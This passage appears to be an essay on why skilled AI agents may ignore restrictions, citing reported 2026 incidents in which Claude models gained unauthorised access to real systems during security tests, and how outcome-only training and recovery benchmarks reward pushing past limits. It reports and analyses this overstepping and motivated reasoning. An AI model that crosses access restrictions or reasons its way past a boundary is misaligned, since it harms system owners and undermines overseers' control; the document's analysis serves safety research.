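Greater skill at troubleshooting therefore does not make an agent better at knowing when to stop. It may make the problem worse, because a skilled agent that ignores a restriction is more likely to succeed than a clumsy one, which usually fails.

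In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one that the UK AI Security Institute reported, partly to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

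The company's account had not always included the models' behaviour. According to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later walked this back. Motivated reasoning suggests that a model may partly recognise a boundary and talk itself into crossing it, so the incidents do not prove that the models mistook a restriction for a fault.

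Training that rewards only finished tasks does not correct either problem, because a rollout that succeeds by ignoring a restriction earns the same reward as one that succeeds while obeying it. Cotra notes that after the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their RL training to improve safety.

Tests of troubleshooting can have a similar effect. Xu and Wu's experiment counted stopping at a rate limit as a failure to recover. Training agents to raise the recovery rate would also train them to carry on past such limits, unless other tasks rewarded them for stopping or asking permission. Those tasks might have to be quite varied, because restraint learned with one kind of restriction may not carry over to others. Lv and colleagues similarly had to teach a model separately to admit defeat and to handle a redirected tool.
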